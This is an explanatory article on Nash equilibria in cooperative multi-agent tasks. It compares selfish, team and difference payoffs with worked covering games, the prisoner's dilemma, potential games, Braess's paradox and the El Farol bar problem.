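# Selfish and counterfactual payoffs in cooperative tasks: which joint actions are Nash equilibria

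## A shared objective, separate choices and three kinds of payoff

In a cooperative task, several agents act separately and a single number rates what they achieve together. The agents may be robots, computer programs, firms or people. Examples in Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* include communication satellites, rated by the amount of information they transfer; planetary rovers, rated by the quality of their scientific data; and network routers, rated by total throughput. Central control is difficult or impossible in many such systems, so each agent chooses for itself, picking the action that gives it the highest payoff. Each agent has its own payoff, which may or may not rise and fall with the group's rating.

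A combination of actions is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent can raise its own payoff by changing its action while the others keep theirs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) dates both the definition and the proof that an equilibrium always exists to 1950. Which combinations are equilibria depends on the payoffs, so the best combination may be stable under one set of payoffs, while the same agents doing the same task may settle on a worse one under another.

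### Two small games

Two small tasks will serve as running examples. Both are covering problems, which *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) studies in general. Several sites each have a value, and each agent chooses one of the sites open to it. The team collects the value of every site that has at least one agent, and a second agent at the same site adds nothing. One of the paper's motivating cases is a group of drones that watch the edge of a wildfire, each deciding where to fly based on what it can see.

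In Game 1, two agents each choose site A, worth 10, or site B, worth 4. The group's rating for each combination is:

| Game 1 | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 10 | 14 |
| Agent 1 at B | 14 | 4 |

In Game 2, Agent 1 chooses A, worth 10, or B, worth 9. Agent 2 chooses A, worth 10, or C, worth 1.

| Game 2 | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 10 | 11 |
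| Agent 1 at B | 19 | 10 |

The agents in Game 1 are interchangeable, so it only matters that they spread out. In Game 2 it also matters which agent gives up A, because agent 1 has an alternative almost as good as A and agent 2 has a very poor one.

### Joint actions and equilibria

A *joint action* a consists of one action for each agent. The actions of everyone except agent i are a₋ᵢ, so a = (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). In Game 1, (A, B) is the joint action with agent 1 at A and agent 2 at B. The *team value* W(a) measures how good a joint action is for the group as a whole. In Game 1, W(A, B) = 14. Other authors write team value as G, or call it "world utility" or "welfare". An *optimum* is a joint action with the highest team value. Game 1 has two optima, (A, B) and (B, A), and Game 2 has one, (B, A), with a team value of 19.

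Agent i's *payoff* uᵢ(a) is the number agent i tries to maximize. It depends on the whole joint action, although agent i controls only its own part.

The remaining definitions are easiest to see in a game even simpler than the two above, taken from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Two agents each choose between two actions, which we can picture as meeting places. If both go to the first place, each receives 3. If both go to the second, each receives 1. If they go to different places, each receives 0. We set the team value equal to the payoff each agent receives.

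A *best response* is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff when the others' actions stay fixed. If the other agent is at the first place, the best response is to go there too, which gives a payoff of 3 instead of 0.

A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a joint action in which every agent's action is a best response to the rest:

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative action aᵢ′.

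The agents are in equilibrium when both choose the first place, and also when both choose the second. The second equilibrium is worse for both, but if only one agent leaves it, that agent's payoff drops from 1 to 0. They could do better only by moving together, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed.

An equilibrium is *strict* if every such change makes the agent that moves worse off. Both of the equilibria just described are strict. If the second place were worth 0, two agents who met there would still be in equilibrium, but not a strict one, because neither would gain or lose by leaving on its own. Ties like this matter to a designer because they give an agent no reason to stay. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) excludes them by defining a set of pay rules as optimal only if the desired action is each employee's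 unique best response, counting actions with identical effects as one.

In a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, agents may choose at random, each with its own probabilities, and no agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own. The standard example is matching pennies. Two agents each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, one of them would do better by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side with probability one half. Nash's existence proof covers mixed equilibria, so it doesn't guarantee a pure one. The covering games of Ramaswamy and colleagues always have a pure equilibrium when an agent's payoff depends only on the value of its site and the number of agents there. Ramaswamy and colleagues use "equilibrium" alone to mean a pure one, and so does the rest of this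 discussion.

Two ratios measure how good the equilibria are. The *price of anarchy* is the team value at the worst equilibrium divided by the team value at the optimum. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the meeting game the equilibria are worth 3 and 1 and the optimum is worth 3, so the price of anarchy is 1/3 and the price of stability is 1. A price of stability of 1 means some optimum is an equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 is much stronger because it means every equilibrium is an optimum.

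Published prices of anarchy and stability may not be directly comparable, for three reasons. First, the price of anarchy can depend on whether mixed equilibria are counted. The meeting game has one in which each agent goes to the first place with probability 1/4 and expects a payoff of 3/4, and counting it lowers the price of anarchy from 1/3 to 1/4. Second, papers differ on whether the optimum is the numerator or the denominator. The definitions above follow Ramaswamy and colleagues in making it the denominator, so both prices are at most 1. Garrido-Merchán, who traces the price of anarchy to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999 and the price of stability to Anshelevich and colleagues in 2008, makes it the numerator, which changes the meeting game's price of anarchy from 1/3 to 3. Third, a price may describe one game or a guarantee over a whole class of games. Ramaswamy and colleagues mostly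 want the guarantee, because their designer has to fix the payoff rule before knowing the agents, the sites or the values.

### Three payoff designs

An optimum can be made stable by giving each agent a payoff of 1 if it does its part of the optimum and 0 if it does anything else. Groves calls this the "paid worker" scheme and objects that whoever sets the payoffs must know both what every agent did and what every agent should have done, which is too much to expect in a complex organisation. The three designs below don't require knowing the optimum in advance.

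The *selfish payoff* counts only what the agent itself receives. For a driver it might be the driver's own travel time. In the two covering games it is an equal share of the agent's site:

uᵢ(a) = (value of agent i's site) / (number of agents at that site).

At (A, A) in Game 1, each agent receives 5. An agent can calculate this payoff knowing only the value of its site and how many other agents are there. Equal shares also add up to the team value, and *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) identifies equal sharing as the only rule of this type for which this is true in every instance.

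The *team payoff* gives every agent the team value itself:

uᵢ(a) = W(a).

At (A, A) in Game 1, each agent's payoff is 10, so the payoffs add up to 20 although the team has collected only 10. This doesn't matter if the payoffs are just numbers in a program and nobody has to pay them out. The "profit-sharing" scheme in Groves, a fixed salary plus a positive fraction of the organisation's payoff, is also a team payoff, because neither the salary nor the size of the fraction changes which action is best. Calculating a team payoff takes more information than calculating a share of a site. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that every router in a large network would need the throughput of the entire network at every step.

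The *difference payoff* is the team value minus the team value had this agent done something else:

uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the *baseline action*, which the designer fixes beforehand. It may be absence from the task, some default action, or an average over the agent's actions. The payoff is the team value of the joint action minus the team value when the baseline replaces agent i's action and everyone else's action stays the same. The second value is a counterfactual, since it describes something that did not happen. At (A, A) in Game 1, with absence as the baseline, the remaining agent still collects 10, so each agent's difference payoff is 10 − 10 = 0. If the baseline is site B instead, the counterfactual for agent 1 is (B, A), worth 14, so agent 1's payoff is 10 − 14 = −4.

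The three designs compare as follows at two joint actions of Game 1, with absence as the baseline and agent 1's payoff first:

| Payoff design | At (A, A), where W = 10 | At (A, B), where W = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (equal share) | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| Team | 10, 10 | 14, 14 |
| Difference | 0, 0 | 10, 4 |

The selfish payoff and the difference payoff are the same when the agents are at separate sites, but differ when agents share a site. An agent at a site that another agent already covers still gets an equal share under the selfish payoff, but gets nothing under the difference payoff.

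The difference payoff goes by several names. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses "marginal contribution" for the version with the agent's absence as the baseline, and "identical interest" for the team payoff. The 2011 routing paper uses "wonderful life utility", because the subtracted term is roughly the value of a world in which the agent "had never existed". Researchers on learning agents mostly say "difference reward". All these versions subtract a term that agent i's own action cannot change. So when agent i alone changes its action, its difference payoff and the team value change by the same amount, which is why the optimum is stable. A payoff is an *aligned payoff* if an agent's own change of action raises it exactly when that change raises the team value. The literature on collectives calls such a payoff "factored", and *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*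 gives the general rule that the team value minus any function of the other agents' moves has this property.

### What "cooperative" means

In all three designs, each agent looks for the action with the highest payoff for itself. The designs differ in how they define that payoff, so an agent with a team payoff is no more generous than one with a selfish payoff. Calling the task "cooperative" therefore means only that it has a team value, whatever the agents' motives.

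In practice, a team can easily have a cooperative task without its members behaving cooperatively. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025), in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals*, study teams whose members nominally share an objective but act to reduce their own costs. Reaching the shared optimum often requires a sacrifice that a member may refuse to make. For example, a haulier may have to accept a longer journey to reduce the whole network's costs, or a wireless device may have to spend its own energy relaying other devices' data.

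*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) uses "cooperative" more narrowly, only for settings in which all agents have the same reward function. By that definition, Game 1 is cooperative with team payoffs and "mixed" with selfish ones, although the sites, actions and team value are identical. Both usages are common, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses before applying its results about "cooperative" agents.

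### Where the question came from

Economists studied the problem first, from opposite assumptions about selfishness. Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* argues that selfish investors attend to the private product of their resources, so self-interest will not make the national income as large as it could be when part of the product benefits or burdens other people. Team theory instead assumed that members have common interests, although they control different decisions and may have different information (Radner, 2018). Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization". Radner and Marschak (1955) took up its decision rules in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper that reached a journal in 1962. Team theory studies who should know what and who should decide what. Groves observed that it has no incentive problem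 because team members have no conflict of interest. Groves then added incentives, and showed that if employees maximise their pay, an organisation that chooses its pay rules also chooses the game they play.

The version with artificial agents dates from 1999, when David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA's Ames Research Center began to publish on what they called "collective intelligence". In their 1999 paper *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they take the team value as given and ask which payoffs will make it high when learning agents pursue them successfully. They call this an inverse problem because the designer starts from the desired behaviour of the whole and looks for local rules that produce it, while most sciences start from the rules and work out the behaviour.

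### Payoffs one can write and preferences one finds

How freely a designer can set payoffs depends on the agents. A satellite or a routing program can be given any payoff, so the agents' entire "psychology" is, in the words of Wolpert and Tumer, at the designer's disposal. People and firms already have preferences, and a designer can only add incentives to them. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of anti-trust law, which changes the rewards for certain kinds of business conduct but did not create the wish to make money. Tumer and Wolpert accordingly separate two design tasks, assigning payoffs to agents that have none and adding incentives to payoffs that already exist. Air traffic falls under the second, since a designer can influence pilots and controllers but not program them.

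The second task is harder in at least two ways. First, the pay rules have to reward truthful reports as well as good decisions, because, as Groves shows, a manager whose own division keeps its profits may do better by sending head office false information. Wolpert and Tumer see no need for auctions and other devices that elicit honest answers, because an artificial agent whose payoff the designer wrote has no private wishes to report. Second, a payoff of 10 for each of two robots costs nothing, but if the agents are people and the payoffs are payments, someone has to provide the 20.

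## Testing whether a joint action is an equilibrium

The definition of a Nash equilibrium is also a recipe for testing one. Given a joint action a and a payoff for every agent:

1. Choose an agent i and an alternative action aᵢ′.
2. Keep the other agents' actions fixed and calculate the change in agent i's own payoff, uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).
3. If the change is positive, reject a. It is not an equilibrium.
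4. Otherwise go on to the next alternative, and then to the next agent. If none of the changes is positive, a is an equilibrium. If all of them are negative, it is a strict one.

The test depends only on the payoff of the agent that changes its action. If a change raises that agent's payoff even slightly, the joint action a is not an equilibrium, however much the other agents lose.

The prisoner's dilemma is a quick example. These are the payoffs in Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, with agent 1's payoff first:

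| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents cooperate, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and that one gain is enough to show that the joint action is not an equilibrium. If only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so joint defection is a strict equilibrium and the only pure one.

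Testing one joint action takes little computation. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, every agent has 4 alternatives, so the test takes at most 40 checks. Finding all the equilibria this way would require testing all 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. With 20 agents, one test takes at most 80 checks, but there are about 95 trillion joint actions. A designer who already has a candidate, such as a known optimum, can therefore test it even when there are too many joint actions to test them all.

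Each check requires the payoff of a joint action the agents did not take. An assessor who has only a log of the agents' behaviour knows uᵢ(a), but needs a model, a simulator or an experiment to find the payoffs of the 40 alternatives.

### Private gains and effects on the rest

The test uses payoffs and the optimum is defined by team value, so some link between the two is needed to tell whether an optimum will pass. For any payoff, split the team value into agent i's payoff and everything else:

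W(a) = uᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(a).

If the payoffs add up to the team value, as equal shares do, Rᵢ is the sum of the other agents' payoffs. When agent i alone changes its action,

change in W = change in uᵢ + change in Rᵢ.

When an agent changes its action, the change in uᵢ is its private gain, and the change in Rᵢ is its effect on the rest. An optimum fails the test exactly when some agent can gain privately by changing its action. Since no change of action raises W at an optimum, the rest must then lose at least as much as that agent gains.

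If the team value in the prisoner's dilemma is the sum of the two payoffs, joint cooperation is optimal, with a value of 4. An agent that defects from it raises its own payoff by 1 but lowers the other agent's by 2, so the team value falls to 3. Joint defection is stable, although its team value is only 2, because an agent that switched to cooperating would lower its own payoff by 1. The switch would raise the other agent's payoff by 2 and the team value to 3.

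Smyrnakis and Veres (2018), in *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams*, describe a drone with the same kind of choice. Its battery is low, and it can land at once or pick up a parcel first. Landing at once is safe and low-cost for the drone, but makes the team's mission fail. They suggest removing the private gain from landing early, either by giving the drone's own costs a much smaller weight than the mission's or by setting the cost of a failed mission well above the highest cost the drone could bear.

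The three payoff designs differ in what happens to Rᵢ when agent i moves:

| Payoff design | Rᵢ, the rest of the team value | Effect of agent i's move on Rᵢ | Condition for an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | W minus what agent i receives | Any size, either sign | No single change brings a private gain |
| Team | 0 | None | No single change raises W |
| Difference | W(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | None | No single change raises W |

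Team and difference payoffs therefore have the same Nash equilibria. Garrido-Merchán proves this for any fixed baseline action, and adds that the same moves count as improvements under both payoffs. Every optimum is an equilibrium under both. Under a selfish payoff an optimum may not be an equilibrium, though it can still be one if no agent has a private gain from deviating.

### When actions are quantities

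An agent that chooses a quantity, such as its transmission power, has infinitely many alternatives, so nobody can check them one by one. If its cost is convex in its own choice, checking small changes is enough. A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so an agent that cannot reduce its cost by a small change cannot reduce it by a large one either.

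Xu and colleagues use this to find when selfish agents do no harm. They work with costs, which agents try to minimize, and compare how fast agent i's own cost changes with its choice to how fast the team's cost does. If the agents weigh costs as the team does, the difference between these slopes is agent i's marginal effect on the other agents' costs. If an agent weighs delay or energy differently from the team, the difference also includes that disagreement.

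For convex costs and one quantity per agent, the theorem gives conditions under which every selfish equilibrium is an optimum. At each equilibrium, for each agent, either the team's slope must be zero or the agent's own slope and the team's slope must have the same sign nearby. If an agent's quantity is between its limits, its own slope is zero at equilibrium, so the team's slope must be zero there too. The same-sign condition covers agents at a limit. For example, a transmitter at full power might benefit from still more power, which does no harm if the team would also benefit.

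### Person-by-person optimality

With a team payoff, a joint action is an equilibrium if no agent can raise W by changing its action alone. Team theorists call this *person-by-person optimality*. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) uses the term as a synonym for a Nash equilibrium within a team. Every optimum is person-by-person optimal, but so is meeting at the worse of the two places in the earlier example, because neither agent can raise W by leaving on its own.

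In team theory, members often have different information, and each needs a rule that turns what it observes into an action, so the test applies to rules. A set of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only its own rule.

Under some conditions a person-by-person optimum must also be a team optimum, so checking each member's deviations separately is as good as a full search. Yüksel and Saldi credit Radner with the foundational results and present a later generalisation. It requires that the team's cost function be convex and differentiable in the members' actions, and that no member's action affect what another member observes. Under these and some further technical conditions, decision rules are optimal for the whole team if they satisfy each member's own first-order condition (a slope of zero, given what that member observes).

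The reason is easiest to see without the uncertainty. Suppose the agents are at a joint action that is not an optimum. The cost is convex, so it starts to fall as soon as they move in a straight line towards an optimum. It is also smooth, so its slope along that line is the sum of the slopes due to each agent's part of the move. This sum is negative, so at least one agent's slope is negative, and that agent could reduce the cost by making a small change alone. The joint action is therefore not person-by-person optimal.

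When a shared cost is convex but not smooth, a joint action can be a Nash equilibrium without minimizing the cost. Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y and share the cost 3|x − y| + |x + y|, which is convex but has creases. At x = y = 1 the cost is 2. If one agent moves alone, the first term rises by three times the distance moved and the second falls by at most that distance, so neither agent wants to move. If both moved together to x = y = 0, the cost would fall to 0.

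Freight routing can meet all the conditions. *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) models shippers that divide their goods among several routes, where the team's cost on each link grows with the square of the total volume. That cost is convex and smooth, so if all the shippers minimise it, no equilibrium is worse than the team optimum. Agents that choose among separate sites, as in Games 1 and 2, have no intermediate actions, so the result does not apply to them.

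### Potentials

Testing joint actions one at a time does not show whether agents that keep improving their own payoffs will ever reach an equilibrium. In some games a single function settles this. A *potential* is a function Φ of the joint action whose change equals the mover's payoff change whenever one agent moves alone:

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The same Φ has to work for every agent, every pair of its actions and every combination of the others' actions. The definition comes from Monderer and Shapley (1996). With a team payoff, W is itself a potential, and the same is true of a difference payoff. But a game can have a potential even if its agents have different payoffs and no designer planned it, as in this example from Garrido-Merchán:

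| Payoffs and potential | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: top | 2, 2 (Φ = 0) | 4, 4 (Φ = 2) |
| Agent 1: bottom | 5, 4 (Φ = 3) | 1, 0 (Φ = −1) |

We can test whether a game has a potential Φ by adding up each mover's payoff change around closed loops of single-agent moves. If a potential exists, the sum around any loop equals the total change in Φ, which is zero because the loop ends where it began. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, also states the converse, that a game has a potential if the sum is zero for every four-move loop in which one agent moves, another moves, and then the first and second move back in turn. Longer loops need no separate check because they break up into four-move loops and loops in which only one agent moves, and the latter always sum to zero.

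The example has only one four-move loop. Start at (top, left):

- Agent 1 moves to the bottom and gains 3.
- Agent 2 moves to the right and loses 4.
- Agent 1 moves back to the top and gains 3.
- Agent 2 moves back to the left and loses 2.

The sum is 3 − 4 + 3 − 2 = 0, so a potential exists. If Φ is 0 at (top, left), the running total gives 3 at (bottom, left), −1 at (bottom, right) and 2 at (top, right), as in the table. Adding the same constant to all four values would give an equally valid potential.

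The deviation test gives the equilibria:

| Joint action | Agent 1's change if it moves | Agent 2's change if it moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (top, left) | +3 | +2 | Rejected |
| (top, right) | −3 | −2 | Strict equilibrium |
| (bottom, left) | −3 | −4 | Strict equilibrium |
| (bottom, right) | +3 | +4 | Rejected |

The two pure equilibria, (top, right) and (bottom, left), are the joint actions from which no player can raise Φ by changing only their own action. The same is true of the pure equilibria in any game with a potential. A joint action that maximizes the potential is therefore always an equilibrium, and a finite game with a potential has at least one pure equilibrium.

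A potential also guarantees that agents reach an equilibrium if they take turns and move only when they gain. Each such move raises Φ, so the agents never return to an earlier joint action. Since the number of joint actions is finite, the moves must end, and they end only when no agent can gain by moving. Game theorists call this the *finite improvement property*.

The final joint action depends on the starting point and on which agent moves first. From (top, left), the agents end at (bottom, left) if agent 1 moves first and at (top, right) if agent 2 does. If both agents instead respond at once, they move from (top, left) to (bottom, right), where both want to change again, and a second simultaneous move returns them to (top, left). They can repeat this cycle forever, even though the game has a potential and two strict equilibria.

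A joint action can have a high potential but a low team value. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential of 0 if both agents cooperate, 1 if one defects and 2 if both defect, while the corresponding team values are 4, 3 and 2. Each move that raises the potential therefore lowers the team value, and agents that keep making such moves stop at mutual defection, which has the lowest team value in the game. An assessor who learns that a system is a potential game knows that improving moves will end, but still has to check how the potential relates to W.

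Matching pennies has no potential. The winner of each round receives 1 and the loser −1, so the loser can gain 2 by turning its coin over. The other agent is then the loser and can gain 2 by turning over its own coin. After four such moves the coins are back where they started, and the gains sum to 8. If the game had a potential, they would sum to 0.

Checking every loop takes a lot of computation. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, there are about 1.76 billion loops, the product of 45 pairs of agents, 100 ways to choose two actions for each member of a pair, and 390,625 combinations of actions for the other eight agents. It is usually better to look for a potential in the payoff formula, as with team and difference payoffs. Selfish payoffs may have a potential only in special cases. For instance, Yildiz shows that a model of firms competing on price has one only if the demand functions are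 linear and symmetric.

### Exact and ordinal potentials

The potentials defined so far are *exact*, meaning they change by the same amount as the mover's payoff. An *ordinal potential* must rise whenever the mover's payoff rises, but it can rise by any amount. A *weighted potential* lies between the two. When an agent moves, it changes in proportion to the change in that agent's payoff.

The difference between exact and ordinal potentials matters when agents measure their payoffs on different scales. Suppose we square agent 1's payoffs in the example, so that 2, 4, 5 and 1 become 4, 16, 25 and 1. The agent ranks its actions as before, so the equilibria and the improving moves stay the same. But the sum around the loop is now 21 − 4 + 15 − 2 = 30, so the game no longer has an exact potential. The old Φ is still an ordinal potential, so every sequence of improving moves still ends.

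A loop with a nonzero sum therefore rules out only an exact potential. A loop in which every mover gains, as in matching pennies, also rules out an ordinal potential, because no function can rise at every step and return to its starting value.

An agent's payoff is aligned if the agent's own move raises it exactly when that move raises the team value W. If every agent's payoff is aligned, W is an ordinal potential by definition. A designer can rescale aligned payoffs, even differently for each agent, and every joint action that maximizes W will still be a Nash equilibrium.

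### Where the test misleads

An equilibrium with ties may not last. In the variant of the meeting game where the second place is worth 0, one agent can leave that place without loss, and the other then gains 3 by following. Recording the smallest loss among the checks as well as the result is useful, because if that loss is zero, the agents may move away from the equilibrium.

Near-ties are hard to judge when payoffs are estimated from a noisy simulation. If each of 40 independent checks has a 5% chance of showing a false gain, a true equilibrium will fail the test 87% of the time.

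Testing every pure joint action also misses mixed equilibria. The example from Garrido-Merchán has one in which agent 1 chooses the top with probability 2/3 and agent 2 chooses the left with probability 1/2. Agent 1 then expects 3 from either action and agent 2 expects 8/3, so neither gains by changing. If the team value is the sum of the payoffs, its expected value is about 5.7 in this equilibrium, compared with 8 and 9 in the two pure equilibria.

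The deviation test also works for a mixed equilibrium if expected payoffs replace payoffs. Each agent's expected payoff only has to be compared with its expected payoff from each single action, because the expected payoff from choosing at random is an average of those. The number of checks hardly grows, but each takes more computation. If ten agents all randomise over five actions, one expected payoff is an average over 1,953,125 combinations of the other agents' actions.

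Finally, a joint action can pass the test even if two or more agents would gain by changing their actions together, as when both agents go to the worse of the two meeting places. Loftin and colleagues point out that learning agents can settle on the worse equilibrium of such a game even if each does nearly as well as it could against its partner's average behaviour.

Two agents who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma would also gain by switching to cooperation together. In the meeting game, the agents only need a way to move at the same time, because neither has a reason to leave the better place once they reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each agent would gain by defecting again once both cooperate, so the payoffs have to change.

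Stricter kinds of equilibrium also rule out gains by groups of agents who change their actions together, but they are harder to test. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, there are 720 ways for exactly two agents to change their actions. If groups of any size can change their actions, the test has to compare the joint action with all 9,765,624 others.

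## Why selfish payoffs settle below the optimum

Under equal sharing, the payoffs in Game 1 are as follows, with agent 1's first:

| Game 1, equal shares | Agent 2 at A | Agent 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 at A | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| Agent 1 at B | 4, 10 | 2, 2 |

If both agents are at A, each receives 5 and would receive only 4 by moving alone to B, so (A, A) is a strict equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium, because A gives an agent the higher payoff whatever the other agent does. If the other agent is at B, choosing A yields 10 instead of 2. The team collects 10 when it could collect 14, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 10/14, or about 0.71.

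The optimum (A, B) fails the deviation test because agent 2 can gain by moving to A:

| Agent 2 moves from B to A | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's payoff | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Agent 1's payoff | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Team value | 14 | 10 | −4 |

Agent 1 already covers site A, so agent 2 adds nothing by going there. The 5 that agent 2 receives comes entirely out of agent 1's payoff, and the team loses the 4 from site B. Under equal sharing, an agent receives the average value per agent at its site, while the team value depends on what the agent adds.

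Agent 2 prefers A only because B is worth less than half as much as A. If B were worth 6, agent 2 would stay at B and the optimum would be stable. The team loses the largest share of the optimal payoff when B is worth just under half of A, because it then collects 10 out of almost 15.

The team's result therefore depends on how much an agent loses by sharing a site. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) studies this for any number of agents and sites, with animals spreading over patches of food as its main example. An agent alone at a site receives its full value, and agents who share a site each receive a multiple of that value set by how many of them are there. The agents cannot coordinate, so they all choose sites with the same probabilities. If sharing doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, they all go to the best site, and a team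 of k agents may collect only about 1/k of what it could. If agents split a site's value equally, the team collects at least half of what it could. The only rule that gives the best result for every set of site values is to give nothing to agents who share a site. Harsher rules, which give these agents a negative payoff, do worse for some site values.

In Game 1, that rule leads each agent to choose A with probability 5/7, and the team collects about 11.1 on average. This is the highest average possible when both agents use the same probabilities, and it is more than the 10 under equal sharing. The rule is the same as the difference payoff with absence as the baseline.

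### Braess's paradox

Road traffic has the same problem: when drivers choose routes selfishly, an extra road can make trips longer. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a simple version of Braess's paradox. One unit of traffic, made up of very many drivers, travels from a start to a destination by an upper or a lower route. Each route has a fixed link, which always takes 1 unit of time, and a variable link, which takes x units, where x is the share of all traffic that uses it. The variable link comes first on the upper route and second on the lower route.

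Each route takes x + 1, so drivers divide evenly between them and everyone's journey takes 1.5. If one route had more traffic, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. This equilibrium is also the optimum.

Now suppose a new link, which takes no time, joins the midpoints of the two routes. Drivers who cross it take both variable links and avoid both fixed ones. While the others are evenly divided, the first driver to cross needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Crossing is always faster than either old route by the share of traffic still on that route, so traffic settles only when everyone crosses. Both variable links then carry all the traffic, and the journey takes 1 + 1 = 2. A driver who went back to an old route would also need 2, so nobody gains by switching.

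The old result is still possible with the new link. If a share c of the traffic crosses and the rest divides evenly, the average journey takes 1.5 + c²/2, which is lowest when nobody crosses. But when a share c is already crossing, the next driver to switch saves (1 − c)/2 and delays the others by a total of (1 + c)/2 in the same units. The driver considers only the saving. Pigou had described this gap between private and social cost on roads and proposed a toll to close it.

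Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, give a version with four drivers. The fixed links take 45 minutes, and the variable links take 10 minutes for each driver on them. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. After the new link opens, the drivers can switch one at a time, alternating between the upper and lower routes:

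| Drivers who have switched | Latest switcher's time | Added to the other three, in total | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 260 |
| 1 | 65 → 50 | +20 | 265 |
| 2 | 75 → 60 | +20 | 270 |
| 3 | 75 → 70 | +30 | 295 |
| 4 | 85 → 80 | +30 | 320 |

Every switch saves time for the driver who makes it but raises the total travel time. In the end, each journey takes 80 minutes, and a driver who returned to an old route would need 85. Each driver has correctly minimised a sensible quantity, their own travel time, and Kwon and colleagues stress that nobody has driven badly or exploited a flaw in the objective.

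The paradox also occurs in practice. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites observations in New York, Boston and Seoul, and *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites work on roads, internet traffic and power grids.

In Braess's paradox, as in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone is worse off at the equilibrium than at the optimum, so drivers could all agree to close the new link. In Game 1, however, the agent that goes to B at the optimum receives 4, compared with 5 at the equilibrium. It would refuse to go to B unless the other agent, which would receive an extra 5 at A, gave it at least 1 of that gain.

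### Crowding without roads, and contributions that benefit others

The El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, is a congestion problem with no road network. Each week, N people decide independently whether to go to a bar. In the version in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), those who go receive U if at most L people attend and lose C if more do, while those who stay at home receive 0. With these payoffs, every joint action in which exactly L people attend is a strict pure equilibrium, although Wolpert and Tumer describe the problem as having no pure equilibrium. Anyone who left would give up U, and anyone who joined would make the bar too crowded and lose C. These equilibria are also optima, and with 100 people and room for 60 there are about 10²⁸ of them. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's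 bar problem* likewise finds a huge number of pure equilibria in its variant. The difficulty is agreeing on who stays at home. If everyone instead attends with the same probability, they are in equilibrium only if the average payoff from going equals the 0 from staying at home, so on average nobody benefits from the bar. People may do better in practice. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites laboratory experiments with a similar game, in which firms decide whether to enter a market of limited size, and the number of entrants came close to the efficient level.

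With gradual crowding, selfish choices can waste most of the value even if the agents coordinate perfectly. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer let 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. A night with y agents is worth y·exp(−y/6), shared equally among them, and this value is highest at six agents. Each agent therefore prefers the least crowded night, and the only equilibrium attendance is 24 agents every night, with a total value of about 3.1. The optimum puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. It is not stable, because an agent on the crowded night receives almost nothing and would receive 0.31 by moving to another night, although the six agents already there would together lose 0.34.

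These payoffs add up to the team value, so any change that benefits every agent also benefits the team. Wolpert and colleagues point out that this property does not prevent the bad outcome, although it sounds like a reasonable requirement for a payoff design. The agents reach that outcome through moves that benefit only the agent making them.

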